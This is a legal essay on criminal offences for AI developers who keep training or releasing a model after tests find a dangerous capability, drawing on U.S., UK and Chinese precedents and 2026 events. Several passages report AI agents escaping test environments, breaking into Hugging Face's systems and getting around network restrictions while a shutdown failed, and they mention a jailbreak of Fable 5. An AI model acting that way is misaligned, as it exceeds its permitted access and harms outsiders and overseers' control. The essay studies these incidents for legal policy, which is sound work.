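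In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court reinstated the conviction of the president of a company that had shipped adulterated and misbranded drugs. The offense, a misdemeanor, did not require proof that Dotterweich knew about the shipments. A "responsible share" in them was enough, the Court reasoned, because company officers could at least inform themselves, while the public was "wholly helpless". Justice Murphy dissented, arguing that guilt is personal and that courts should not impute it to someone who did not know of the wrongdoing unless the legislature has clearly told them to.

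The U.S. Supreme Court returned to the question in *United States v. Park* (1975). Park was president of Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees, and inspectors had found signs of rodents in its Baltimore warehouse. He testified that he had assigned sanitation to "dependable subordinates". Prosecutors then produced a letter the Food and Drug Administration had sent him the year before the Baltimore inspection, warning of similar conditions in Philadelphia. Largely the same people were responsible for sanitation in both places. The Court upheld his conviction because he had the authority to prevent or promptly correct the violation and failed to do so. It also allowed defendants to argue that they were "powerless", in which case the government must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that they were not.

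Park was fined $50 on each of five counts, which is a reason not to rely on his case to justify a long prison term for an AI executive who knew nothing. The case does support a smaller penalty for running a company in which warnings travel too slowly. A statute could require developers to get every positive result to someone with the power to stop training within 24 hours, and fine the responsible executive for failing to set up such a system. If a middle manager withheld the report for three days, that manager is a more obvious defendant than the executive. The specimen statute would not cover a manager with no authority over training, so it needs a separate offense of deliberately withholding a positive result.

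California's civil suit against OpenAI, filed in November 2026 over its agents' intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face, also relies on earlier warnings. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, knew that its models could behave destructively, and "ignored or missed signs" in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped their test environment. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants a judge to order changes to the company's practices and make it give up related profits. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified.

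These are allegations, and the suit cannot produce a criminal conviction. A criminal court would also have to decide whether a defendant "ignored" a warning sign or "missed" it, because someone who ignores a sign has seen it and may be reckless or worse, while someone who misses it may only be negligent. Foreseeability concerns what a company could have anticipated, so it cannot by itself prove what anyone knew. General warnings about AI and hacking are especially weak evidence that an executive knew a specific model had a specific capability. An earlier positive test of the same model would be much stronger evidence.

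### The board that overrules its safety staff

Suppose the board meets on day 50. The safety staff explain that the model has the capability and recommend stopping, but most of the directors vote to continue. Those directors know of the finding, have the power to end the run and choose not to, so they are the clearest candidates for the serious offense.

Even so, the law should not treat the safety staff's opinion as automatically correct, because evaluators can be wrong. Directors who had heard a credible second opinion might honestly believe that the capability was absent, but those who had discussed only the cost of delay would find that hard to claim. Anyone who voted against continuing and could not otherwise stop it should be able to use the "powerless" defense from Park's case. If a manager had softened the staff's report before it reached the board, the directors would know only what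 was in the softened version, and the manager should be liable instead.

*Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), a civil complaint over a user's death, makes a similar allegation, that Altman personally overruled his safety team to release GPT-4o after the company compressed months of safety testing into one week. Even if the plaintiff proved this, it would not be a post-finding offense, because cutting tests short is different from continuing after a positive result.

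### What the company knows

Courts attribute employees' knowledge to their company because a company has no mind. *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm* traces the basic American rule to a 1909 Supreme Court decision that made corporations answerable for the knowledge of agents acting within their authority. An evaluator who reads a positive test at work is such an agent. In the invented case, the company therefore knows of the finding on day 40, three days before the executive does.

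The case is harder when no single employee knows enough. One team might find that a model can design viral DNA that evades commercial screening, while another finds that it can write a reliable laboratory protocol. If the listed capability requires both, there may be nobody at the company who realizes that the model has it.

The Bank of New England prosecution is the leading American case on combining what individual employees know. On 31 occasions, a customer, James McDonough, withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by handing one teller several checks, each for less than $10,000. The bank had to report cash transactions above $10,000 but did not report these. The trial judge told jurors that if employees A, B and C each knew part of the reporting requirement, "the bank knows them all". The jury convicted the bank but acquitted the two head tellers who stood trial. The First Circuit upheld the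 conviction and called the instruction necessary because large companies divide knowledge among their employees.

The case is less sweeping than that instruction suggests. A former teller testified that one of the head tellers had known the withdrawals were reportable and had once chosen not to report McDonough because he was "a good customer". The jury also had to find that the bank acted willfully, either through an employee who willfully failed to report or through "flagrant organizational indifference". Combining employees' knowledge was therefore not enough by itself to convict. The specimen statute requires only knowledge, so if courts applied collective knowledge to it, they could convict a company without finding that anyone had behaved badly.

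Critics have made much the same complaint about the collective-knowledge doctrine in general. *Getting Comfortable with Collective Knowledge* quotes Hagemann and Grinstein's 1997 warning that it could punish a company for negligence. In *United States of America v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), a civil case about false claims for government money, the D.C. Circuit rejected a jury instruction on collective knowledge. Crowell & Moring's *"Collective Knowledge" Rejected* (2010) quotes the court's objection to "piecing together scraps of innocent knowledge" held by different officials. Some courts have followed the Bank of New England approach, but Covington's *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (2026) notes that acceptance has "by no means been universal".

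The argument for collective knowledge is that, without it, companies may benefit from keeping their employees ignorant. Diamantis (2019), in *Functional Corporate Knowledge*, accepts that problem but wants a different solution. He explains that the ordinary rule makes a company easier to prosecute the more its individual employees know, and he calls collective knowledge a "ham-handed" correction. His own test would consider how well the company managed its information and how obvious the fact would have been to similar companies. That may work for banks, but very few companies train frontier models, and they keep many of their results confidential, so a court would have little basis for comparison.

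The sensible compromise is to fine a company when even one employee learned of a dangerous capability at work and the company failed to act within the reporting period. If several employees each knew only part of the finding, prosecutors should also have to prove flagrant indifference, such as a decision to keep biology teams from comparing results.

Britain attributes crimes to companies differently. Under section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, in force since June 29, 2026, an organization commits any offense that a senior manager commits while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. The rule previously covered only certain economic crimes, as CMS's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* explains. According to Withers' *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a senior manager is someone who plays a significant role in decisions about all or a substantial part of the organization's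 activities, or who actually manages them. Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) stresses that real influence matters more than job title.

An article on Mondaq points out that under section 250, prosecutors do not have to show that the organization authorized or knew of the conduct. Hargreaves (2026), in *Section 250*, adds that good compliance procedures are no defense. But a senior manager must first commit the offense, including its mental element, so prosecutors could not combine what several innocent people each knew. If Britain adopted the specimen statute, section 250 would make the company liable from day 43, when the executive knew of the finding and let training continue. The evaluator's knowledge on day 40 would not be enough.

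### The evaluator who cannot stop the run

The evaluator learns of the finding first but has no power over the training run. Punishing evaluators for the company's decision would be unjust and would discourage people from doing the job. The specimen statute mostly avoids this problem by covering only individuals with authority over training, use or release, but two risks remain.

An evaluator who runs a second test on day 41 is "using" the model after a finding. The statute should exempt tests whose purpose is to confirm or measure the capability, or it will forbid the most useful response to a positive result. Staff who kept working on the model might also be at risk. The U.S. Supreme Court observed in Dotterweich's case that everyone who aids and abets an offense is equally guilty, and a prosecutor might argue that these staff aided and abetted the offense. Employees without decision-making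 power should not be liable once they have reported the result to someone who can act on it.

Evaluators also need protection from their employers. An evaluator's report can give the company guilty knowledge under the American rule, and it may delay a valuable product. The law should protect any report made in good faith, including one that a later test contradicts. With the numbers assumed earlier, an evaluator who honestly reported every positive would be wrong more than half the time. If the law protected only correct reports, an employer could fire that evaluator and blame poor work.

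## Making an official notice the trigger

Most disputes about what an executive knew disappear if the crime is defined as continuing after a public authority has ordered the developer to stop. Suppose that on day 47 of the invented case, the authority serves a written notice that names the model and orders the company to halt training. An executive who reads it and lets the run continue gains nothing by arguing that the test was contaminated or that 47% is not a high probability. The prosecution has to prove that the notice was in force, that the accused knew of it, and that the accused did what it forbade, but not that the model had the dangerous capability.

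A few disputes remain. A letter to the chief executive does not prove that the head of infrastructure knew about it. An order to stop training "the model" may or may not cover a later version. The company may also believe that the authority had no power to issue the order. Careful drafting can deal with the first two problems, but the third has already come up in practice.

### What notice costs

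A notice takes time because the authority has to learn of the test result, study it and decide what to do. If the company reports the result on day 43 and the authority needs three weeks, the notice arrives on day 64, four days after training ends. It could still prevent the internal use and the public release. If the company had already published the weights, a notice could not recall the copies people had downloaded.

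The authority also can't issue a notice about a danger it doesn't know of. A factory inspector can see that a machine has no guard, but a regulator cannot see a test score on a company's servers unless the company reports it or the regulator tests the model itself. If defying a notice were the only crime, a company could avoid liability by keeping its results secret.

Officials who can order a company to stop training or deploying a model can also use that power to punish the company for something else. In February and March 2026, during a dispute over the use of AI in warfare and mass surveillance, President Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defense contractors from doing business with it. After the government submitted its justification, the US District Court for the Northern District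 of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the record "slim". Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported the ruling in August, about six months after the first measures, and noted that a narrower case was still pending in a federal appeals court. The judge had already temporarily blocked some of the measures. Without such early relief, a company facing an arbitrary order has to choose between losing months of business and risking prosecution.

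### Notice offenses in Britain, China and the United States

Legislatures have made official notice the trigger for offenses in other fields. In Britain, section 22 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* lets an inspector serve a prohibition notice that stops a dangerous activity, and section 33 makes it a crime to disobey the notice. Article 286-1 of China's criminal code (numbered 286a in China Daily's *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2020) applies to network service providers that refuse an order to correct security failings.

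The American example is export control, where the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can tell a company that it needs a license for a particular export. Lawyers call this an "is informed" notice. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* sets out one version of this power.

| | UK prohibition notice | Chinese order to correct | US "is informed" notice |
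|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An inspector's opinion that an activity involves a risk of serious personal injury | A regulator's order to a provider that has failed in its legal security duties | BIS's notice of an "unacceptable risk" of military-intelligence use in listed countries |
| Appeal | To an employment tribunal; the notice stays in force unless the tribunal suspends it | None in the article | To a senior Commerce official within 45 days; the order stays in force unless that official suspends it |
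| Maximum penalty for an individual | Two years in prison and an unlimited fine | Three years in prison and a fine | 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine |
| Is harm required? | No | A listed harm or "other serious circumstances" | No |

The British model suits AI best. An inspector can act before an activity begins, so a similar notice could stop a planned release. The inspector must specify what creates the risk, and the ban ends once the company has fixed it. According to Gateley's *Served with a prohibition notice*, notices usually take effect at once and appear on a public register. An inspector's opinion is a low threshold for stopping a business, but an independent tribunal can overturn the notice, and the maximum sentence for breaching it is fairly short.

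The way a British notice ends will not transfer easily to AI. A factory owner can fit a guard and show it to the inspector, but an AI developer may have no accepted way to remove a capability or prove that it is gone. A notice about a model would therefore have to specify which safeguards or test results would end it. Otherwise a temporary order could become permanent because nobody knows how to satisfy it.

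China's harm requirement would defeat much of the purpose of a post-finding offense. Under Article 286-1, refusing the order is a crime only if the refusal leads to a consequence such as a serious leak of user data, or involves "other serious circumstances". Xinhua's *Clarified rules on handling online information crime to take effect* (2019) explains that judicial guidance set one threshold at more than 500 items of sensitive user information, such as location or credit data. Under an AI law with the same requirement, a developer could defy an order for months and commit no crime until the refusal caused harm. Prosecutors might use the "other serious circumstances" clause earlier, but a developer could not tell in advance what it covered.

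Article 276a of the same code is a more useful model. It punishes employers who refuse to pay wages after an official order, but the court may reduce or waive the punishment if the employer pays before prosecution and the delay has caused no serious consequences. An AI statute could similarly allow leniency for developers that stop late, so that they still have a reason to stop.

The American model has the longest prison sentence and offers little independent review. Under *Appeals and Judicial Review*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a company appeals to the Under Secretary who runs BIS, who may refuse an informal hearing and whose decision is final. The US Code's *Administrative procedure* section on export control exempts these decisions from the statute that people normally use to challenge arbitrary agency action in court. A company can apply for the license, but BIS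 reviews applications under this rule "with a presumption of denial".

The US Code's *Penalties* section allows prison only for willful violations, and willfulness required extra proof in the Bank of New England case. An executive who read an order but sincerely believed it did not cover online access to a model might therefore escape conviction.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government used this power against two AI models in June 2026. Anthropic had released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos model with cybersecurity safeguards, on June 9. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg article carried by News Times, reports that "until further notice" Anthropic needed a license to export or transfer the Mythos or Fable models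 to any destination or to any "foreign person", including one in the United States. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), based on a copy of the letter that Reuters saw, adds that Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties".

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. The company disabled both models for every customer that night, which the letter had not demanded, because it could not block only foreign users at short notice. On June 26, a second letter exempted certain "trusted partners" and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the restrictions on Mythos 5. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026) reports that the order ended on June 30. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude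 Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick based the withdrawal on BIS's evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the models.

The government's reasons for acting are much less certain. The letter cited the risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models, but gave no facts showing why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company, which had an interest in describing the problem as small, said it had received only verbal evidence and that the technique found minor flaws that other public models could also find.

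Other explanations have even less support. At a congressional hearing in July, BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, declined to confirm or deny a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He also acknowledged that there had been no interagency review and said none was required. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) noted speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic because of their earlier dispute. The timing makes that suspicion understandable but does not prove it. The claim that the government had approved Fable 5's release comes from one unnamed person close to the company, who spoke to Reuters.

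The legal basis was also doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that BIS had published three advisory opinions saying remote access to cloud software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests BIS lacked it. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using a rule about military intelligence in particular countries to restrict every foreign person. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, had sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that the government had exceeded its statutory authority.

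The order resembled a post-finding offense in that defying it could have led to prosecution. But the letter contained no finding that either model had a listed dangerous capability. If Anthropic was right about the jailbreak, the concern was the risk remaining after safeguards. The order also restricted who could access the models and did not stop training. Anthropic complied, so no criminal court had to decide whether the order was valid or what counted as a willful violation.

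Both models were offline within hours of the notice, and nobody had to investigate who at Anthropic knew what. But early access does not guarantee that a government will act before a model launches. Anthropic says the government had helped test the safeguards in the weeks before Fable 5's launch, yet the notice came three days after the release.

Anthropic's strongest objection was to the standard. It argued that no developer can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so recalling a model over one narrow bypass would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Such a standard would be a serious fault in a criminal statute, because if a notice can rest on a weakness that every model has, the authority can choose any company it likes. A private letter makes selective treatment harder to detect, which is why Representative Gregory Meeks complained at the July hearing that officials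 were making major policy through letters to individual companies.

### The Senate draft and Anthropic's draft

In its response to the June order, Anthropic supported a stopping power under a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Two proposals for such a power became public in the following months.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), drawing on a Reuters report, described a bill that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating. The bill would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators had not settled how far the power would reach or who would run the safety tests.

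Anthropic's draft, which Politico published on October 16, sets a narrower test. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), the government could block a release if the model posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or AI beyond human control. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* adds that outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as this did not affect the evaluators' independence.

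The drafts differ most in who has to go to court. Under the Senate draft, the government blocks the release and the company sues. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), Anthropic's draft requires the government to persuade a court of the danger before it can block anything. Anthropic's version protects better against a repeat of June, but it could be too slow when a release is days away.

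The word "imminently" may be an even greater obstacle. Even with strong evidence that a model like Mythos Preview had the dangerous capability, a government lawyer would struggle to apply the word to it, because Anthropic judged its catastrophic risk very low. A post-finding offense should let the authority act on the capability, because attackers may already have the weights by the time an attack is imminent.

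Neither draft is law. In mid-September the Senate negotiators had not published a text, though Cruz had said the Senate Commerce Committee might hold a session to amend and vote on a bill. Anthropic's draft is a company's lobbying proposal. After criticism in October, Anthropic said it would rewrite its wording on overriding state laws, which it called "not precise enough". Any bill that the current Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Both proposals, as reported, concern release, so neither would let the authority stop the training run in the invented case.

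### Two offenses instead of one

A legislature could create a serious offense for defying a notice and a narrower one for continuing after the company itself finds a dangerous capability. The American export rule combines the two triggers. One paragraph forbids an export without a license when the exporter has "knowledge" of a military-intelligence use, and the next applies after BIS has sent a notice. An exporter with that knowledge therefore needs a license even if BIS has not sent a notice.

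For AI, the notice offense could work in two stages. A single positive test would justify a notice lasting perhaps 14 days, while the company and the authority tested again. To extend it, the authority would have to convince an independent tribunal that the model probably had the listed capability. The longest sentences would apply only to people who defied the extended notice. The tribunal could still be wrong, but someone who continued after losing a fair hearing would be far more culpable than an executive who misjudged a test report.

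A company should have to obey the first notice even if it disputes the evidence, because a court cannot undo the theft or publication of model weights. But the law should not imprison anyone for defying an order that the authority had no power to issue. With this exception, some executives will be tempted to defy a notice because their lawyers think the authority lacked that power. The exception is still worth having, because without it an official could threaten prison under a law never meant to cover AI models, and the company would have to comply until a court intervened.

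The narrower offense would cover the time before a notice and cases where no notice arrives. It could be the minor offense already suggested for people who know of a finding and fail to pause, retest or report. Hiding the finding from the authority deserves a heavier penalty. If concealment carried a small fine and defying a notice carried years in prison, an executive who intended to continue would be safer saying nothing. Where prosecutors can prove that the model had the capability and that the executive knew it, deliberate concealment should carry the same maximum sentence as defying a notice.

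In the invented case, an executive who reported the result on day 44 might receive a notice on day 47. Continuing to train after that for longer than an orderly shutdown requires would be the notice offense. An executive who hid the result would receive no notice, and training could continue to day 60 and release could go ahead on day 120. Prosecutors could still bring charges under the narrower offense, but they would have to prove what the executive knew without a government notice as evidence.

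## Continuing as an act and failing to stop as an omission

An executive who hides the positive test on day 43 may not have to do anything else for training to continue, because the run is already under way and will go on to day 60 unless somebody stops it. The specimen statute applies to a person who continues to train the model or fails to take a required step, but it does not define "continues" or list any required steps.

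### What the law might forbid

Five activities could count as continuing after a dangerous capability is found. Each can add to the danger, but the law should allow some forms of each.

| Activity | How it can add to the danger | What the law should still allow |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | It may strengthen the capability | Training meant to remove the capability |
| Internal use | The model can act on the company's own systems and beyond them | Tests that confirm or measure the capability |
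| Public release | Outsiders can use the capability | Limited access that the authority has approved |
| Copying the weights | Thieves get another target | A move to safer storage |
| Training another model on the outputs | The second model may learn the capability | Training a filter to recognize dangerous answers |

If legislators leave out internal use because customers never touch the model, the law will not cover harm that an unreleased model does to outsiders. In July 2026, an OpenAI model under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described that model as unreleased.

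Publishing a model's weights should carry a heavier penalty than offering access over the internet, because a company can switch off access, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but cannot recall copies of the weights.

A flat ban on copying would backfire because it would stop a company from moving the weights from a research cluster that many employees can access to a locked system. The law should instead forbid copies that give more people access.

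Training one model on another's outputs, known as distillation, is the obvious way around the other four bans. Suppose the company stops the run on day 43, has the half-trained model answer 100,000 laboratory questions, and trains a smaller model on the answers. It has not trained or released the original further, and nobody has tested the smaller model. The statute could treat producing those answers as a use of the original. It could also extend the finding to the smaller model until tests show that it lacks the capability. This rule should cover only deliberate training by people who know of the finding, because a model's outputs spread online and end up in other companies' data by accident.

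### A run that nobody touches

One can describe the 17 days of training after the report as an act, because the company's chips are changing the weights the whole time, or equally as an omission, because the executive may do nothing during that period.

A run can continue when the company wants it to stop. On September 20, 2026, an agent that OpenAI was training got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours. The Beijing business newspaper 北京商报 (2026), in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练*, reported that human reviewers received the alert three minutes after the system raised it. Whether such a delay counts as an omission depends on whether the people who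 saw the alert had the power to stop the run.

Criminal law usually punishes an omission only when the person had a legal duty to act. In the traditional English example, someone who watches a stranger drown in shallow water commits no crime. One reason is that an order to act restricts liberty more than a ban on a particular act does. Another is that an omission alone doesn't show who is to blame. Everyone on Earth failed to stop the training run on day 43, so a court has to ask who had a duty to stop it.

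A duty to act can come from a statute, a contract, a public office, a close relationship or voluntarily taking on someone's care. In *R v Pittwood* (1902), a railway gatekeeper failed to close a level-crossing gate, and a train killed the driver of a cart. The gatekeeper's contract with the railway gave him a duty to act, and a court convicted him of manslaughter. In *R v Dytham* (1979), a police officer who did nothing while a man died outside a nightclub was guilty of misconduct in a public office.

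An AI executive also has a contract, but it probably requires finishing the model, and the employer may well want the training run to continue, whereas Pittwood's employer wanted the gate shut. Pittwood's crime also required a death, which an offense of continuing after a dangerous capability is found would not.

The *Model Penal Code* allows liability for an omission if the law defining the offense expressly provides for it, or if another law imposes a duty to act. A legislature could therefore settle the question with one sentence of statutory text. Two English cases help show how to word it.

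### The car on the constable's foot

In *Fagan v Metropolitan Police Commissioner* (1969), a constable was directing Fagan to a parking place when Fagan drove onto the constable's foot, possibly by accident. The constable told him to get off. Fagan replied that the constable could wait, switched off the ignition and moved the car only after further requests. Magistrates convicted him of assaulting the constable. On appeal, Fagan argued that he had no criminal intent when he drove onto the foot, and that afterwards he had merely failed to move.

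Two of the three judges agreed that a mere omission could not be an assault, but they treated driving onto the foot and staying there as one continuing act. That act became a crime when Fagan knew the wheel was on the foot and decided to leave it there. Justice Bridge dissented because he could not identify any act by Fagan after the car came to rest.

In the invented case, the report on day 43 corresponds to the constable's shout. The company began training innocently, learned of the finding and kept going. Justice Bridge's objection is weaker here than in Fagan's case, because a training run performs new calculations every second, while a parked car does nothing. On this reasoning, the company's conduct could become criminal from day 43, after whatever short period the law allows for an orderly shutdown.

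The analogy works less well for individuals. Fagan had driven the car and was sitting in it. Suppose the executive joined the company on day 20 and inherited the run. A court would have to stretch the idea of a continuing act to cover someone who had not started the run and only let it continue.

It also fails once training has ended. The judges distinguished a continuing act from a finished act whose results continue. If the report had arrived on day 70, the capability would have been the lasting result of finished training. Fagan's case could then have applied only if the company did something new, such as start internal use.

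The law already prohibited deliberately pinning a constable's foot under a car, so the court in Fagan's case decided only whether he knew in time to be guilty. Training a model is ordinarily lawful, so the idea of a continuing act can help a prosecutor only if a statute forbids continuing.

### The smoldering mattress

*R v Miller* (1983) deals with danger that someone has created by accident. Miller was squatting in a house in Birmingham when he fell asleep with a lit cigarette and set fire to his mattress. He woke, saw it smoldering, moved to another room and went back to sleep. The fire damaged the house. He was convicted of arson, and the House of Lords upheld the conviction. Lord Diplock reasoned that people who discover they have accidentally started a fire must do what they can to stop it, which for Miller might have meant putting it out or calling the fire brigade.

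Miller's case is closer to the post-finding offense because he began innocently, discovered the danger later, and committed the crime by ignoring it. The case also covers someone who does nothing, and it would still apply if the report arrived after training had ended.

But Miller could see his mattress smoldering, whereas the executive on day 43 has one test result and, on the numbers assumed earlier, a 47% chance that the capability exists. A fire also spreads by itself, while stored weights harm nobody until someone uses, steals or runs them. Miller had committed arson because the fire damaged the house, but the AI executive would face prosecution even if no harm had occurred. Miller also started the fire himself, whereas the executive who arrived on day 20 did not create the risk.

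Almost anyone can deal with a small fire or telephone someone who can, but a developer may be unable to remove a dangerous capability. Miller's case therefore supports a duty to stop and call for help, but gives little support to a duty to make the model safe.

American courts don't have to follow either decision, and a legislature should not leave the choice to them. British road traffic law makes it an offense to "cause or permit" another person to drive without insurance. An AI statute could forbid anyone with authority over a model from causing or permitting the listed activities after a finding. "Cause" would cover an executive who orders the run to continue, and "permit" would cover one who knows it is continuing and doesn't stop it.

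### Duties after a finding

A ban on continuing covers only further training or deployment, but some dangers remain after these stop. A statute should also impose duties to stop, secure the weights, report and preserve evidence.

The duty to stop should apply by default in cases of doubt. Under monitoring rules that OpenAI described in August 2026, a likely breach of a critical security boundary triggers an alert to the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot show conclusively within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. Thirty minutes may be too short for a disputed biology test, but the default is right because anyone who wants to continue has to justify it. The law should also require a working shutdown system. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published two months after the September failure, a central system can now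 halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

Stopping training or deployment does not protect the model's weights from theft. The duty to secure them should require specific steps, such as reducing the number of people with access, recording every attempt to open the files and banning unnecessary copies. A law that simply required the company to keep thieves out would make it guilty of a crime if a skilled thief succeeded.

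The duty to report works better with a post-finding offense than with a production crime. If producing the capability were itself illegal, reporting a positive test would be close to a confession, and an individual might have a constitutional right to stay silent. Under a post-finding offense, an executive who reports on day 44 admits only that a test was positive, since the crime would lie in what the executive did next.

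Preserving evidence can conflict with safety. Deleting the weights would keep them from thieves, but it would destroy the best evidence of whether the capability was real, some of which might clear the executive. The company could instead keep one encrypted copy offline, together with the prompts, answers, test logs and internal messages, until the authority agrees that the copy can be destroyed. Good records also help outsiders reconstruct events. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI and two independent research firms published technical accounts of the July intrusion on August 26, about five weeks after OpenAI discovered it.

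### The Gree executives

American prosecutors have sent executives to prison for failing to report a dangerous product. Charley Loh, the chief executive of Gree USA, and Simon Chu, its chief administrative officer, were part-owners of the company. They sold dehumidifiers from a Chinese manufacturer, Gree Zhuhai, that could catch fire. The recall notices covered a larger group of Gree dehumidifiers and linked them to more than 450 reported fires, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Corporate Executives Convicted in First-Ever Criminal Prosecution for Failure to Report*. Courthouse News reported that Loh and Chu kept selling machines they knew could catch fire instead of recalling them.

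Section 15 of the Consumer Product Safety Act requires companies to report dangerous defects to the Consumer Product Safety Commission. According to the law-firm account *Corporate Executives Are Sentenced in First-Ever Criminal Prosecution for Failure to Report* (2025), a grand jury indicted the two men on March 28, 2019, on charges that included wire fraud and violations of the Act. In November 2023, a jury convicted both men of conspiracy to defraud the commission and of failing to provide the required information, but acquitted them of wire fraud.

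Prosecutors wanted sentences of up to 10 years, while the defense asked for probation. In June 2025, Judge Dale Fischer sentenced Chu to 38 months in prison and Loh to 40 months. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Corporate Executives Sentenced in First-Ever Criminal Prosecution for Failure to Report* states that each man also received three years of supervised release. The fines were $5,000 for Chu and $12,000 for Loh. No ruling on an appeal is known.

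The convictions show that a criminal duty to report can work, even against people who also committed obvious acts. Loh and Chu went on selling, but they were convicted of failing to report, not of fraud. A prosecutor in an AI case could similarly prove that an executive hid a positive test without proving that the executive cheated anyone.

The case also gives two reasons for caution. The Act dates from 1972, and this was the first criminal prosecution for failing to report under it, so a reporting crime can go unused for decades. The case also took more than six years to go from indictment to sentences, by which time an AI model would be obsolete and its evaluators might have forgotten what they told the executive.

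The defense also complained that the two Americans went to prison while the Chinese parent company received a deferred prosecution agreement, which suspends prosecution as long as the company meets certain conditions. A court sentenced Gree USA separately, however. In an AI case, prosecutors might face the same temptation to settle with the company that trained the model and seek prison for the executives who are easiest to reach.

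### Unexpected results in pathogen research

An experiment on a virus can also produce an unintended danger, for instance by making the virus spread more easily. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued on July 20, 2026, bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. This is research that seeks, achieves or carries a substantial risk of certain outcomes, such as a more transmissible or vaccine-resistant pathogen, and that could seriously harm society.

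Under the policy, if federally funded research "may meet" the definition at any time, the lead scientist must halt it immediately and notify the funding agency and two contacts at the research institution within 24 hours. "May meet" is about as low a threshold as an AI company's "cannot rule out", but it triggers only a pause and a report.

The penalty applies to "failure to recognize and report" unanticipated results. A scientist or institution can lose current federal funding and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years. The penalty covers a scientist who honestly overlooked the danger, so it goes further than the specimen statute, which requires knowledge.

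The policy does not make such research a crime. CITI Program stresses that it does not ban all privately funded research, and the policy states that stopping such work everywhere in the United States would take further legislation. But it requires recipients to confirm that their compliance is material to federal payments under the False Claims Act, so a scientist who lies about compliance could face a civil suit. Purely computational research is mostly exempt, so the policy would not stop a company from training a model to design viruses.

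The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* explains that an earlier policy from 2024 was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days, but they took more than 14 months. In late July 2026, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) announced that the agency was working on implementation. Research institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their review bodies. Until the new system is in place, the government is keeping its suspension of federally funded research that might be dangerous gain-of-function work.

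Some scientists worry that the policy will stop useful work. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reported warnings from infectious disease experts that restricting carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. The policy does not prohibit developing essential medical products, but scientists may need to study a dangerous pathogen before they know which product to develop. AI developers would have the same problem if the law made them stop all work on a dangerous model.

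### Safety work and its limits

The exemption already suggested for tests that confirm or measure the capability must also cover building safeguards and trying to remove the capability, because both involve conduct that the offense would otherwise forbid. Building a filter may require thousands of examples of the dangerous answers it should block. Removing the capability usually means further training, and testers then have to try to bring it back to see whether the removal worked.

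An exception this broad would be easy to abuse. A company could let the run continue from day 43 to day 60 "to study how the capability develops" and end up with a finished product. Even people who sincerely intend to do safety work can cause serious harm.

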